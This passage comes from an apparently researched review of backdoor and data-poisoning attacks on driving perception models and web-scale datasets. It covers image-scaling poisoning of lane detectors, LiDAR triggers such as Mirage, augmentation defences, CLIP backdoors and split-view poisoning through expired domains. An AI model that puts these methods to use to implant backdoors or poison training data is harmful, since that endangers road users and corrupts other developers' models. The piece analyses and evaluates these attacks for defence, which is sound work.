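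On clean images, the average angle hardly changed. The share of correctly placed lane points was also stable for most detectors, though PolyLaneNet's fell from 89.8 to 87.8 per cent with 100 poisoned images. A developer would probably attribute such a small change to normal variation between training runs.

The angle is a limited measure of danger. The detectors output points in the image, and Han and colleagues describe no conversion to positions on the road, so a turn of 20 degrees is probably an angle in the image rather than the vehicle's change of course. An average over 50 images also does not show how many of them the attack affected.

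In their introduction, Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96 per cent with less than 3 per cent poisoned data. In an appendix, however, they describe the success rate as "very low" by a conventional measure. They attribute this to the measure, which counts every boundary in the image, while the attack affects only the vehicle's own lane. This explanation is reasonable, but the basis for the 96 per cent figure remains unclear, and the angles are better evidence.

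### An image that changes when it shrinks

A reviewer who overlays the annotation on the image can see that a boundary veers off the road. The second version of the attack, which Han and colleagues call clean-annotation, avoids this error because the delivered image shows no cones and its annotation matches the visible lanes. The image changes only when the training software shrinks it.

Cameras record more pixels than most networks accept. TuSimple images, for example, measure 1,280 by 720 pixels, while PolyLaneNet takes images of 320 by 180. The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel from every four-by-four block. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are kept can replace the whole small image while altering one sixteenth of the large one. At full size, the changed pixels look like faint noise.

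Other shrinking functions blend several neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when such functions are vulnerable. If an image shrinks by a factor β in each direction, and the function blends pixels from a window σ pixels wide, the share *r* of pixels that affect the result is at most

$$r\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

The attacker can hide the changes if the share is small. If the share reaches 1, every pixel may matter, and the attacker has to make changes all over the image, where people are more likely to see them.

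Han and colleagues start with an ordinary image *s* of, say, a right-hand bend. They also prepare a small image *t* of a left-hand bend with the two cones in it. They then look for an altered image *a* that minimises

$$\lVert a-s\rVert_2+\lVert \mathrm{scale}(a)-t\rVert_2$$

The first term keeps *a* close to the image of the right-hand bend at full size, and the second makes its scaled-down version show the left-hand bend with cones. The annotation still describes a right-hand bend, so the network trains on an image of a left-hand bend with cones, labelled "right". It later predicts a right-hand bend when the cones appear on a left-hand one.

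For each direction of the attack, Han and colleagues made the poisoned images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends in the training set. On test images with cones, the average rotation angle was between 21 and 35 degrees, depending on the detector and direction. Without cones, the poisoned and unpoisoned detectors differed by at most 0.2 degrees.

This version requires more knowledge than the first. The attacker must know the shrinking function, though Han and colleagues suggest preparing poison for each of the few common functions. The attacker also needs the size of the small image, as Quiring and colleagues point out. The four detectors in the experiment used four different sizes, so an attacker who did not know the detector would also have to guess the size.

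### How visible the hidden image is

Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people manipulated photographs. Most missed the hidden picture when OpenCV or TensorFlow, two common programming libraries, shrank the image by a factor of more than 5. The participants always noticed it with two common functions of a third library, Pillow, because those functions widen their window as the image shrinks more.

The lane detectors shrink their images much less, by factors of 1.6 to 4. Three of the four use an OpenCV function with a window four pixels wide, so at these factors every pixel may affect the result. The fourth, UltraFast, uses one of the Pillow functions for which viewers always saw the hidden picture. Han and colleagues also surveyed 21 open-source lane detectors and found that 11 used Pillow.

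The changes may still be harder to see in road images. Quiring and colleagues hid one picture inside an unrelated one, whereas two highway scenes share much of their sky and asphalt. An annotator checking thousands of frames also looks less carefully than a volunteer in a study. Han and colleagues showed that the second version can create a backdoor, but they report no test of whether it would get past human reviewers.

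Quiring and Rieck (2020) had already combined poisoning with image shrinking in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, where they hid a small black square in training images for an object classifier. Hiding the square did not weaken the backdoor, which worked almost perfectly when 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned. Their images shrank by a factor of 8, which made hiding the square easier.

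### Inspecting what the model sees

In the second version of the attack, a reviewer who opens the delivered file at full size sees a different image from the one the network receives. To catch the attack, the reviewer needs to see the annotation drawn on the shrunk image. The image must be shrunk with the same library, function and target size as in training, because another function might discard the hidden picture. The mismatch between the lanes and the annotation is then as visible as in the first version.

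Han and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could find the poison this way, but argue that few would in practice, because shrinking and training usually run as one program. They are combined for convenience, though, and a developer can instead save the shrunk images before training begins, which adds little work compared with the training itself.

Software can also search for manipulated files. One method shrinks each image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tested this method and several others on ordinary photographs. This method was right about 98.5 per cent of the time when the attacker had replaced the whole picture, but no better than guessing when the attacker had hidden only a small pattern. Another method looks for the regular spacing of the changed pixels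 and was right about 90 per cent of the time on small patterns. An attacker who knows about it can evade it, so the researchers recommend using both kinds of method. The lane attack replaces a whole road scene, which should make it easier to detect than a small pattern, but these studies did not test the methods on lane images.

A developer can also prevent the attack by changing the shrinking function. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight, so a few altered pixels have little influence. In tests by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, traces of the hidden picture remained but no longer fooled the network. When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced this work, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

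### Defences that did not fit

Many defences against backdoors assume that the model is a classifier. Neural Cleanse searches for a possible trigger for each class, and STRIP checks whether the predicted class stays the same when other images are blended into the input. Han and colleagues could not use either defence, because a lane detector has no such classes.

They tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are seldom active and then retrains the network briefly. If it had removed the backdoor, accuracy on images with cones would have risen towards accuracy on clean images. In one test on SCNN, pruning lowered both accuracies and did not remove the backdoor. Accuracy started at 70.5 per cent on images with cones and 94.4 per cent on clean images. It fell to 69.5 and 92.5 per cent after 250 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer were removed, and to 63.4 and 77.7 per cent after 400.

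Against the second version, they tried a filter that replaces suspicious pixels with the median of their neighbours. In the example they show, the cones remained. Quiring and colleagues had found the same kind of filter effective, and the difference may come from the shrinking function. If every pixel contains part of the hidden picture, the filter has no clean neighbours from which to take a median. But spreading the picture this way should also make it easier to see, so the attacker may have to choose between resisting the filter and deceiving a reviewer.

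### From test images to real roads

Han and colleagues also tested their backdoored detectors on two vehicles, a development car for Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned vehicle. The tests took place in a car park and on a normal road. The small vehicle's detector misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. This shows that real cones can activate a backdoor learned from cones pasted into images. Han and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so the result does not show how often this happens.

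In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how sensitive the cone trigger is to changes in the scene. They poisoned 10 per cent of the TuSimple training images (about 360) and tried to shift every lane sideways by 60 pixels. They defined the success rate as the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the attacker's false positions. They rejected the rotation angle as a measure because a larger turn is not necessarily the one the attacker wants. They made the changes to the test images digitally.

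| Detector | Cones as in training | Cones moved | New viewpoint | Sunlight | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 55% | 64% | 51% | 79% |
| UFLD v2 | 95% | 57% | 58% | 51% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 89% | 61% | 62% | 52% | 65% |
| RESA | 96% | 55% | 64% | 56% | 86% |

These figures probably overstate the attack's success. Two simpler triggers scored about 53 per cent on PolyLaneNet in every condition, even when the test images matched the training images. The constant score suggests that the detector was ignoring those triggers, and that about half the points count as successes without any attack. If so, moving the cones or adding sunlight nearly disabled the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the cones at one place in the training images, which probably made the trigger more fragile than one that varied from image to image.

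Their own attack replaces the cones with irregular patches of brown pixels that resemble mud, placed at random and prepared for different kinds of weather. Its average success on LaneATT across the altered conditions was 93 per cent. They then tested it on a small robot driving at 1 km/h on an indoor model road, with 20 runs per setting. The robot left its lane in 90 to 95 per cent of runs with mud stickers on the road, in 75 to 85 per cent with dirt on the lens, and in 5 to 10 per cent with neither. Unlike the vehicle tests by Han and colleagues, this experiment includes control runs and counts, but an indoor model road has little of the variety of real traffic. Ordinary driving would also probably expose a trigger that almost any mud can activate.

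Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tried to make the trigger look more natural. Their method, DBALD, first calculates where on the road changing the pixels would most affect the detector's loss. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then paints mud or a cone there while leaving the lane markings and surroundings largely intact. The attacker has to know which detector the victim will use and, in the main experiments, poisons 10 per cent of the training images.

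Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies, and it flagged only 6 of 100 images with painted cones and 3 of 100 with painted mud. But the annotations are still wrong, with all the lanes shifted, rotated or missing, so a reviewer who displayed them on the image could notice the error.

On CULane, a dataset with many urban scenes, digital cones shifted the lanes found by LaneATT with a success rate of 70 to 74 per cent, depending on the light. Liao and colleagues then photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. On these 100 images, the success rate was 57 per cent. When they added rain, blur or obstructions digitally, it fell to between 45 and 49 per cent.

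Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to not having retrained the detector on images from these sites. Several things differed between the dataset and the road, including the camera, the scenery, and the shape and position of the cones. The detector may also have been less accurate on these roads overall, in which case it would miss the attacker's false positions as well as the true ones. They report neither its accuracy there without cones nor the score of an unpoisoned detector. On CULane, weaker attacks on the same detector scored about 47 per cent, so much of the 57 per cent may not be due to the trigger.

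Tests on a single dataset avoid most of these changes, because the training and test images come from similar cameras and roads, and the same software adds the trigger to both. High scores in such tests are good evidence that a detector can learn a backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how reliably a real object will activate it. Han and colleagues got their strongest results in this kind of test, using 50 images from one highway dataset.

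There is even less evidence that a wrong line leads to a wrong manoeuvre. The distance to the cones changes from frame to frame as the car approaches, and the backdoor may be triggered in only some frames. Driving software may also check the detected lines against earlier frames, a map or other sensors. None of the three groups reports a test in which such information could have overridden the poisoned detector.

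## LiDAR detectors poisoned without changing a label

Many automated vehicles carry LiDAR as well as cameras. A LiDAR sensor sends out pulses of infrared laser light at many angles and measures the echoes. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and usually an intensity, which is the strength of the reflection. Together the points form a point cloud. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that these clouds are sparse and irregular, and that a pulse with no echo counts as empty space. A 3D object detector turns the cloud into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Annotators draw the same kind of boxes on the training scans, so a dirty-label attacker can shrink, move or delete a box, or change its class.

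### Roof loads, stickers and paint

Yan Zhang and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector in 2022. They used large objects as triggers because few laser pulses hit a small one. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these triggers, a cargo bag 1.1 metres long and an exercise ball with a radius of 0.4 metres, both mounted on a car's roof. BadLiDet, a 2023 attack, made small changes to the raw point clouds and did not depend on a trigger of a particular shape.

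BadFusion puts the trigger in the camera image instead. It targets detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data by projecting each LiDAR point onto the image and attaching the visual features there. Most pixels of a small sticker receive no LiDAR point, and the ones that do change from frame to frame, so most of a sticker's pattern is lost. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore used a sticker of a single colour, which looks the same wherever the points fall, and placed it on the part of the car with the most LiDAR points. They shrank the boxes of the cars with stickers in 15 per cent of their training data, about 557 of 3,712 frames from the public driving dataset KITTI. On three fusion detectors, the sticker then caused the predicted boxes to shrink in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. BadDet, an older attack designed for camera images alone, succeeded in 6 to 39 per cent.

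Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, looked for a trigger material that LiDAR would register reliably. A polished surface returns a strong echo only when the laser hits it almost head-on, whereas a rough one scatters light in many directions. They gave each material *M* the score

$$0.2\,R_{\text{specular}}(M)+0.8\,R_{\text{diffuse}}(M)$$

where the first term measures mirror-like reflection and the second scattering. Titanium dioxide scored highest. They simulated its brightness in the training scans by averaging over the angles at which a laser might hit it, and reported a success rate of 93.5 per cent, using data recorded outdoors for their experiments.

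All four attacks alter annotations. BadMDA, a 2025 attack, works without changing them, but the attacker must be one of several vehicles that share the intermediate results of their perception models.

### How Mirage optimises a cluster of points

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) designed a backdoor that needs neither false labels nor access to the victim's detector. As in clean-label attacks on images, the attacker poisons correctly labelled examples of the class they want the detector to report by mistake. The attacker adds a compact cluster of points to a few cars, which keep the label "car". The detector learns to associate the cluster with cars, so it may report a car when the same cluster appears on a pedestrian or cyclist.

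A random cluster is a weak cue, because the detector can already recognise those cars by their shape. Parsons and Li therefore optimise the positions of the points on a surrogate detector. They chose 3DSSD because it processes points directly, which let them calculate how a small movement of each point changes the detector's output. Many other detectors first sort the points into cells, so a small movement has no effect until the point crosses into another cell.

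The surrogate was first trained on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and then on KITTI scans to find only cars. The attack starts with 250 points scattered at random inside a sphere with a radius of 1 metre. Parsons and Li add these points δ to scans *x* that contain cars and adjust their positions to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}\big]$$

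where each term depends on the surrogate's output for the combined cloud *x* ⊕ δ. The first term falls as the surrogate becomes more confident that it sees a car. The second falls as the predicted car moves closer to the cluster's centre, and the third falls when the surrogate proposes several cars near that spot. Nothing in the formula asks for the shape of a car. The intensities stay at their random starting values.

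The optimisation makes 24 passes over 600 KITTI scans. Parsons and Li then replace each point with four slightly displaced copies, because detectors discard some of the points in crowded cells. They add the resulting 1,000 points to one car in each of 16 scans, 0.5 per cent of the 3,260 in the training set. Finally, they further train a published copy of PointPillars, a widely used detector, on the whole set.

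### Results on PointPillars and SECOND

Parsons and Li tested the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in KITTI's validation scans. They counted a misclassification if the detector no longer found the person and reported a car within 3 metres of the cluster's centre, with a confidence of at least 0.1. For comparison, they poisoned a second detector with a random cluster of the same size and number of points.

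They also tested SECOND, a detector with a different internal design, under easier conditions. They poisoned 10 per cent of the scans (326), used a larger cluster of 1,500 points, accepted a car within 5 metres, and applied a looser test of whether the detector no longer detected the person. The last column of the table gives the change in mean average precision on scans without the trigger. This score, out of 100, reflects both missed objects and false detections.

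| Detector and cluster | Pedestrians read as cars | Cyclists read as cars | Average | People missed, no car reported | Change in precision on clean scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random | 29% | 55% | 42% | 58% | −7.7 |
| PointPillars, Mirage | 63% | 83% | 73% | 26% | −6.1 |
| SECOND, random | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 27.5% | −6.0 |
| SECOND, Mirage | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 27% | −5.3 |

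On PointPillars, even the random cluster made the detector miss every person. Optimising the points mainly changed what it reported in place of a person, raising the share of cars from 42 to 73 per cent. Both errors are dangerous, but a planner may predict very different movements for a car and a pedestrian.

The experiment does not establish how much of the effect comes from the poison. Mirage optimises its cluster to look like a car to a clean surrogate, so the cluster might also fool a clean PointPillars, which would make Mirage partly an evasion attack. The test with a random cluster does not settle this, because that detector was poisoned too. Parsons and Li varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 per cent (3 scans) to 15 per cent, but reported no test at zero. The highest success rate in these tests was 83 per cent, only slightly above the main result, with at least ten times as much poison.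 This could mean that 16 scans are nearly enough to implant the backdoor, or that the cluster needs little help from poisoning.

The attack's effect on clean performance is also uncertain. The precision of PointPillars fell from 63.6 to 57.5, which a developer would normally notice. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this drop to the extra training, because the detector with the random cluster lost even more, but that detector had also learned from poisoned scans. Their explanation has better support in the similar losses at all poisoning rates, mostly between 5 and 9 points. The same extra training on clean scans would provide a direct comparison. Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run.

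On SECOND, the random cluster produced more misclassifications than the optimised one, but many of these were low-confidence detections. When Parsons and Li counted only cars with a confidence of at least 0.5, Mirage averaged 25.5 per cent and the random cluster 8 per cent. They attribute the weaker transfer to how the detectors divide up space. PointPillars merges all the points in a vertical column, so a dense cluster stands out whatever its shape. SECOND divides the column into small boxes and keeps more information about height, so it is harder to fool with a cluster that lacks the structure of a car.

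### From added points to a physical object

All the tests were digital, and Parsons and Li say they have not established whether the attack works with a real object. They propose a device made of small chrome reflectors on a thin frame. The frame's struts would be no more than 2 millimetres wide and coated in a black material that absorbs infrared light, which should make them almost invisible to the sensor. A pedestrian could wear the device as a backpack, or a cyclist could fix it to a luggage rack.

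The illustrated device is 0.4 metres across, has 30 reflectors and is meant to make a cyclist disappear from the detector's output. It is much smaller than the trigger in the main experiment, which makes the detector classify people as cars and starts as a sphere 2 metres across. Misclassification stayed low for radii up to 0.9 metres and rose sharply at a radius of 1 metre, so a smaller device would probably not reproduce the 73 per cent.

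Real objects also return fewer points as they get further away and hide whatever is behind them, whereas Mirage adds the same 1,000 points at any distance and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. During poisoning, the sphere rests on the ground and, from the description, seems to sit at the middle of the car. A real device could not occupy the same space as the car's body, so an attacker would have to mount it on or beside the car. Parsons and Li have not yet tested whether a detector learns the association with the device in either position.

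The paper describes an attacker who can only place an object where a data-collection vehicle will pass. This attacker needs no help from an annotator, because the attack requires the correct label, "car", but cannot ensure that enough of the recordings end up in the training set. The experiment tested a stronger attacker who edits the files directly. The 16 poisoned scans were also among the 600 used to optimise the cluster, so this attacker had seen part of the victim's training data.

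Parsons and Li tested no defences, but they give reasons why existing ones might fail. Most were built for classifiers, which give one answer per input, whereas a detector returns a varying number of boxes. A developer could search for compact groups of very bright points on cars, but Parsons and Li expect too many false alarms because traffic signs also reflect strongly. Searching only inside annotated car boxes, where signs rarely appear, would weaken that objection. Number plates also reflect strongly, so the idea would still need testing.

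Another option is to remove stray points before training. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, tested this on a backdoor whose trigger was a small ball of extra points next to an object. Removing the points furthest from their neighbours cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 17.2 per cent on one classifier, but accuracy on clean objects fell from 93.2 to 84.4 per cent. Each of their point clouds contained a single object and 1,024 points. Mirage's cluster is denser, so this filter may remove less of it. In a full driving scan, the filter could also delete the few points that represent a distant pedestrian.

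### Whether an attacker can change the labels

Parsons and Li consider false labels an unrealistic way to poison a driving dataset. They argue that annotations from outside firms or crowdsourcing go through reviews meant to catch such errors, and that companies that annotate their own data tightly control the process. Han and colleagues, by contrast, assumed in their lane attack that a dishonest company supplies the annotations. The disagreement matters for defence because checking labels could stop every attack that relies on false boxes but will not expose Mirage.

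The evidence on who does the labelling favours Han and colleagues. Several driving companies often send this work to outside firms, so only part of the industry keeps it under one company's control. Outsourcing gives outsiders a chance to change labels, but that is not evidence that any of them would do so deliberately.

Parsons and Li have a stronger case where reviewers check every scan. A box that covers half a car is easy to see, and Han and colleagues designed a second version of their attack to hide this error. Sampling gives much less protection when few scans are poisoned. Reviewers who open a random 1 per cent of the data have about a 15 per cent chance of opening at least one of 16 poisoned scans, but an over 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of BadFusion's 557 poisoned frames. Reviewers also miss some errors, as the accidental mistakes in public datasets show. Parsons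 and Li do not measure how often review would catch the altered boxes of earlier attacks.

Neither argument covers an attacker who tampers with a dataset after annotation. In MOBA's threat model, the attacker changes both the scans and the labels of a public dataset and then releases the altered copy. Gao and colleagues likewise imagine a carmaker that buys a poisoned dataset. The carmaker's annotators may never see its labels unless the company rechecks them. Parsons and Li themselves list distributing third-party datasets as a way to insert Mirage. An attacker with that access could usually change the boxes as well, and would keep the correct ones only to avoid detection.

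How realistic the threat of false labels is therefore depends on where a company gets its data. A company that labels every scan itself and checks every bounding box still has to worry about strange objects in the street. One that buys annotated scans has to consider that someone may have tampered with the scans or the labels.

### Whether augmentation washes poison out

Ordinary training steps might weaken poison that label checks miss. Developers already use augmentation to make models more accurate. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested whether it also removes poison, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. For their backdoor, they put the trigger on pictures of the target class and left the labels correct, as in Mirage. The trigger was a patch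 of four by four pixels.

They compared several methods, including mixup and CutMix. Mixup blends two random training pictures and their labels in the same proportion λ:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels according to area.

When all 5,000 pictures of the target class, or 10 per cent of the training set, carried the patch, the backdoor worked every time. CutMix reduced its success rate to 36 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent, while mixup had no effect. With 500 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 57 per cent without either method, 42 per cent with mixup and 23 per cent with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues explain that CutMix often cuts the patch apart, whereas a picture blended by mixup still contains all of it.

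They also tested gradient matching, the targeted attack that uses faint changes to correctly labelled pictures. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 90 per cent of 20 runs. Mixup cut this to 45 per cent, but the rate rose to 72 per cent when the attacker prepared the poison on a surrogate trained with mixup. The most protective augmentation makes several copies of each picture with random pieces blanked out and trains on the copy that is hardest for the model. It held the success rate to 5 per cent, or 20 per cent against an attacker who prepared for it. However, it also reduced clean accuracy from 92.1 to 86.1 per cent, contrary to the paper's title, which says there is no loss in accuracy.

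Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, reached a less encouraging result with data generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces new examples and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The data came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D shapes, not from LiDAR scans. They trained a classifier on 3,000 files in two equal classes and tested it on 600 clean ones. To poison a file, they randomly removed half its points and kept the correct label. They poisoned only one class, at rates of up to 40 per cent.

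In one set-up, the classifier trained directly on the poisoned files. In the other, the GAN trained on them first, and the classifier trained on its output for the attacked class. The other class kept its original files. Lazrag and colleagues defined the success rate as the number of additional shapes of the attacked class that the classifier missed, divided by the number of test files. The table gives averages over five runs.

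| Poisoning rate | Success without the GAN | Success with the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

They appear to have calculated the final figure, 17.6 per cent, over all 600 test files, since the other accuracy measures they report fit that calculation. Only 300 of those files belong to the attacked class, so the figure would understate the effect on that class. It would mean about 106 additional misses, or 35 per cent of the class. They also estimated that the chance of disrupting a vehicle's decision-making rose from 4 to 13 per cent at the highest poisoning rate. That estimate comes from a model of how vehicle functions depend on one another, with some links set by hand, rather than from a driving test.

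Both findings can be right because the two kinds of augmentation treat poison differently. CutMix makes random cuts that do not depend on what the attacker did, so it can break up a trigger. A GAN learns to imitate its training data, including the poison. If a share ρ of that data is poisoned, it learns from the mixture

$$p_{\text{train}}=(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}$$

and a perfect GAN would produce shapes like the poisoned ones at the same rate ρ. That explains why the poison survives, but not why its effect tripled. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that the GAN emphasises features that clean and poisoned shapes share. Their set-up allows another explanation. The classifier saw generated shapes in one class and original shapes in the other, so it may partly have learned to tell generated shapes from originals. All the test shapes were originals, and a GAN trained on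 damaged files would make the difference easier to learn. Using generated shapes in both classes would test this.

Whether a transformation removes a backdoor also depends on the trigger. Gao and colleagues studied an attack that rotates an object by 10 degrees and gives it a false label. The attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time when training included random rotations of up to 10 degrees, but only 11.7 per cent with rotations of up to 20 degrees and 3.4 per cent with rotations of up to a full turn. With the wider ranges, many clean objects had similar rotations and correct labels, so the rotation no longer predicted the attacker's class. Gao and colleagues then designed a trigger that bends different parts of an object by different amounts, which ordinary augmentation seldom does. It still succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time when they removed stray points and also applied rotation,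 scaling, shifting, random deletion and jitter.

The same reasoning applies to detectors for driving. BadFusion succeeded even though its detectors were trained with rotation, scaling, shifting and flipping, none of which adds a sticker to a clean car. Rotation should do little against Mirage either, because a roughly spherical cluster looks much the same from every side. Cutting up or replacing parts of a scan might work better, but Parsons and Li did not test this.

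An attacker can also poison a model through augmentation code, even if the stored dataset is clean. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes three backdoors that can be inserted this way. Developers who download such code therefore need to inspect it as well as the data.

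## Web-scraped and generated data as ways in, and the record of real incidents

In the point-cloud experiment by Lazrag and colleagues, the poison reached the classifier through shapes that another network had generated. Poison can reach vehicle developers in the same way, because they rely on many models and scenes that other people made. Pretrained image encoders, which turn pictures into features, often learn from photographs scraped from the web, and so do many models that draft annotations or search recordings for useful scenes. Simulators and video generators add synthetic traffic. The vehicle team did not collect the data behind these tools and usually cannot inspect it.

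### Encoders trained on captioned web pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a widely used encoder of this kind. It has an image network *f* and a text network *g*, trained together on captioned pictures. Training raises the similarity ⟨*f*(*a*), *g*(*b*)⟩ between a picture *a* and its own caption *b*, and lowers the similarity between the picture and other captions. Developers can then train a classifier on the image features. They can also use CLIP without further training, by comparing a picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choosing the closest. This second method, called zero-shot classification, suits automatic labelling because it needs no labelled examples.

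*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists several ways for poison to reach a CLIP model, including scraped training data, outsourced training and public copies that someone else has fine-tuned. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how much poisoned data an attack on CLIP needs. They used Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web pictures, and paired a target picture with captions about something else. The captions had to vary because training could match the picture to a single caption by moving the caption's features, whereas with many captions it is easier to move the picture's.

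With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, zero-shot classification assigned the target to the attacker's class in 40 per cent of trials. A backdoor needed more poisoned data, with 300 pictures carrying a small checkerboard patch (0.01 per cent) giving a success rate of about 50 per cent. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), 75 poisoned pictures from the same collection were enough for a success rate of 95 per cent.

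A backdoored encoder does not always pass its backdoor to a classifier trained on its features. Carlini and Terzis found that the patch could fool zero-shot classification without fooling such a classifier, and they could not explain why. In *CleanCLIP*, retraining the image encoder on 50,000 labelled images removed the backdoor. A carmaker that retrains an encoder on its own labels may therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but it doesn't get this protection if it uses the encoder unchanged to label or select images.

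Visual prompt learning adapts a network without changing its parameters. Developers train only a pattern that they add to each input. *BadBone* (2026) describes backdoors in networks adapted this way. One attack with 1,000 poisoned samples reached a success rate of 98.6 per cent, about 82 percentage points above the baseline.

### A list of addresses whose contents can change

Publishers of very large image collections often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, copyright or privacy. Each developer downloads the pictures. The list stays the same, but whoever controls an address can replace the picture there after the publisher has reviewed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different data.

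An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, because owners rent domain names for a limited period and anyone can register a name once its owner stops paying. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten collections and counted the pictures whose domains had expired. They also worked out how many of those pictures an attacker could control for 1,000 dollars. The table gives their results for six of the collections.

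| Collection | Pictures | Released | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
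| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for 60 dollars a year. Older collections are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could have controlled 0.1 per cent of it for less than 1,000 dollars.

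Replacing a picture affects only people who download it afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading the collections, the researchers registered six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nobody's data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The count was conservative because it left out anyone who requested fewer than 90 per cent of the pictures on the registered domains.

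The attacker in this scenario can change a picture but not its caption. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough to poison a model by choosing captions in LAION-400M that already mentioned the target class and replacing the matching pictures in their own copy. A model trained with 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, assigned a chosen picture to the wrong class 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, the same number of replacements made a filter for explicit images flag a chosen picture in over 90 per cent of cases.

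They also examined Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic copies. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then preserves it. Because the copying schedule was predictable, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles, although limits on editing would probably have prevented an attack on that scale. Wikipedia could make the order of copying unpredictable, or delay each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections. The same concern applies to other openly edited sources, such as the OpenStreetMap data that some driving pipelines use to select scenes.

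### What hashes prevent and what they cost

A publisher can protect a list of addresses by adding a cryptographic hash of each picture, a checksum made with a function such as SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The developer hashes each downloaded picture and discards any that don't match the published hash. This prevents split-view poisoning completely, provided that the publisher computed the hashes before any attack and nobody has tampered with the list.

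Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the Conceptual Captions pictures from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A developer who enforced the hashes would have lost more than 60 per cent of the pictures still available. Perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

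After the researchers contacted them, publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six of the ten collections, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. The researchers also added hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to switch it on. Two older face collections had published hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three collections released after the warning did not include hashes.

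Developers also cannot count on a list staying available. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that the publishers of LAION-5B withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without the offending links in August 2024. The withdrawal was unrelated to poisoning, but it shows that a publisher can correct a list when somebody finds a problem. The correction does not change copies that developers have already downloaded or models they have trained on them.

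### A fixed number of examples or a fixed share

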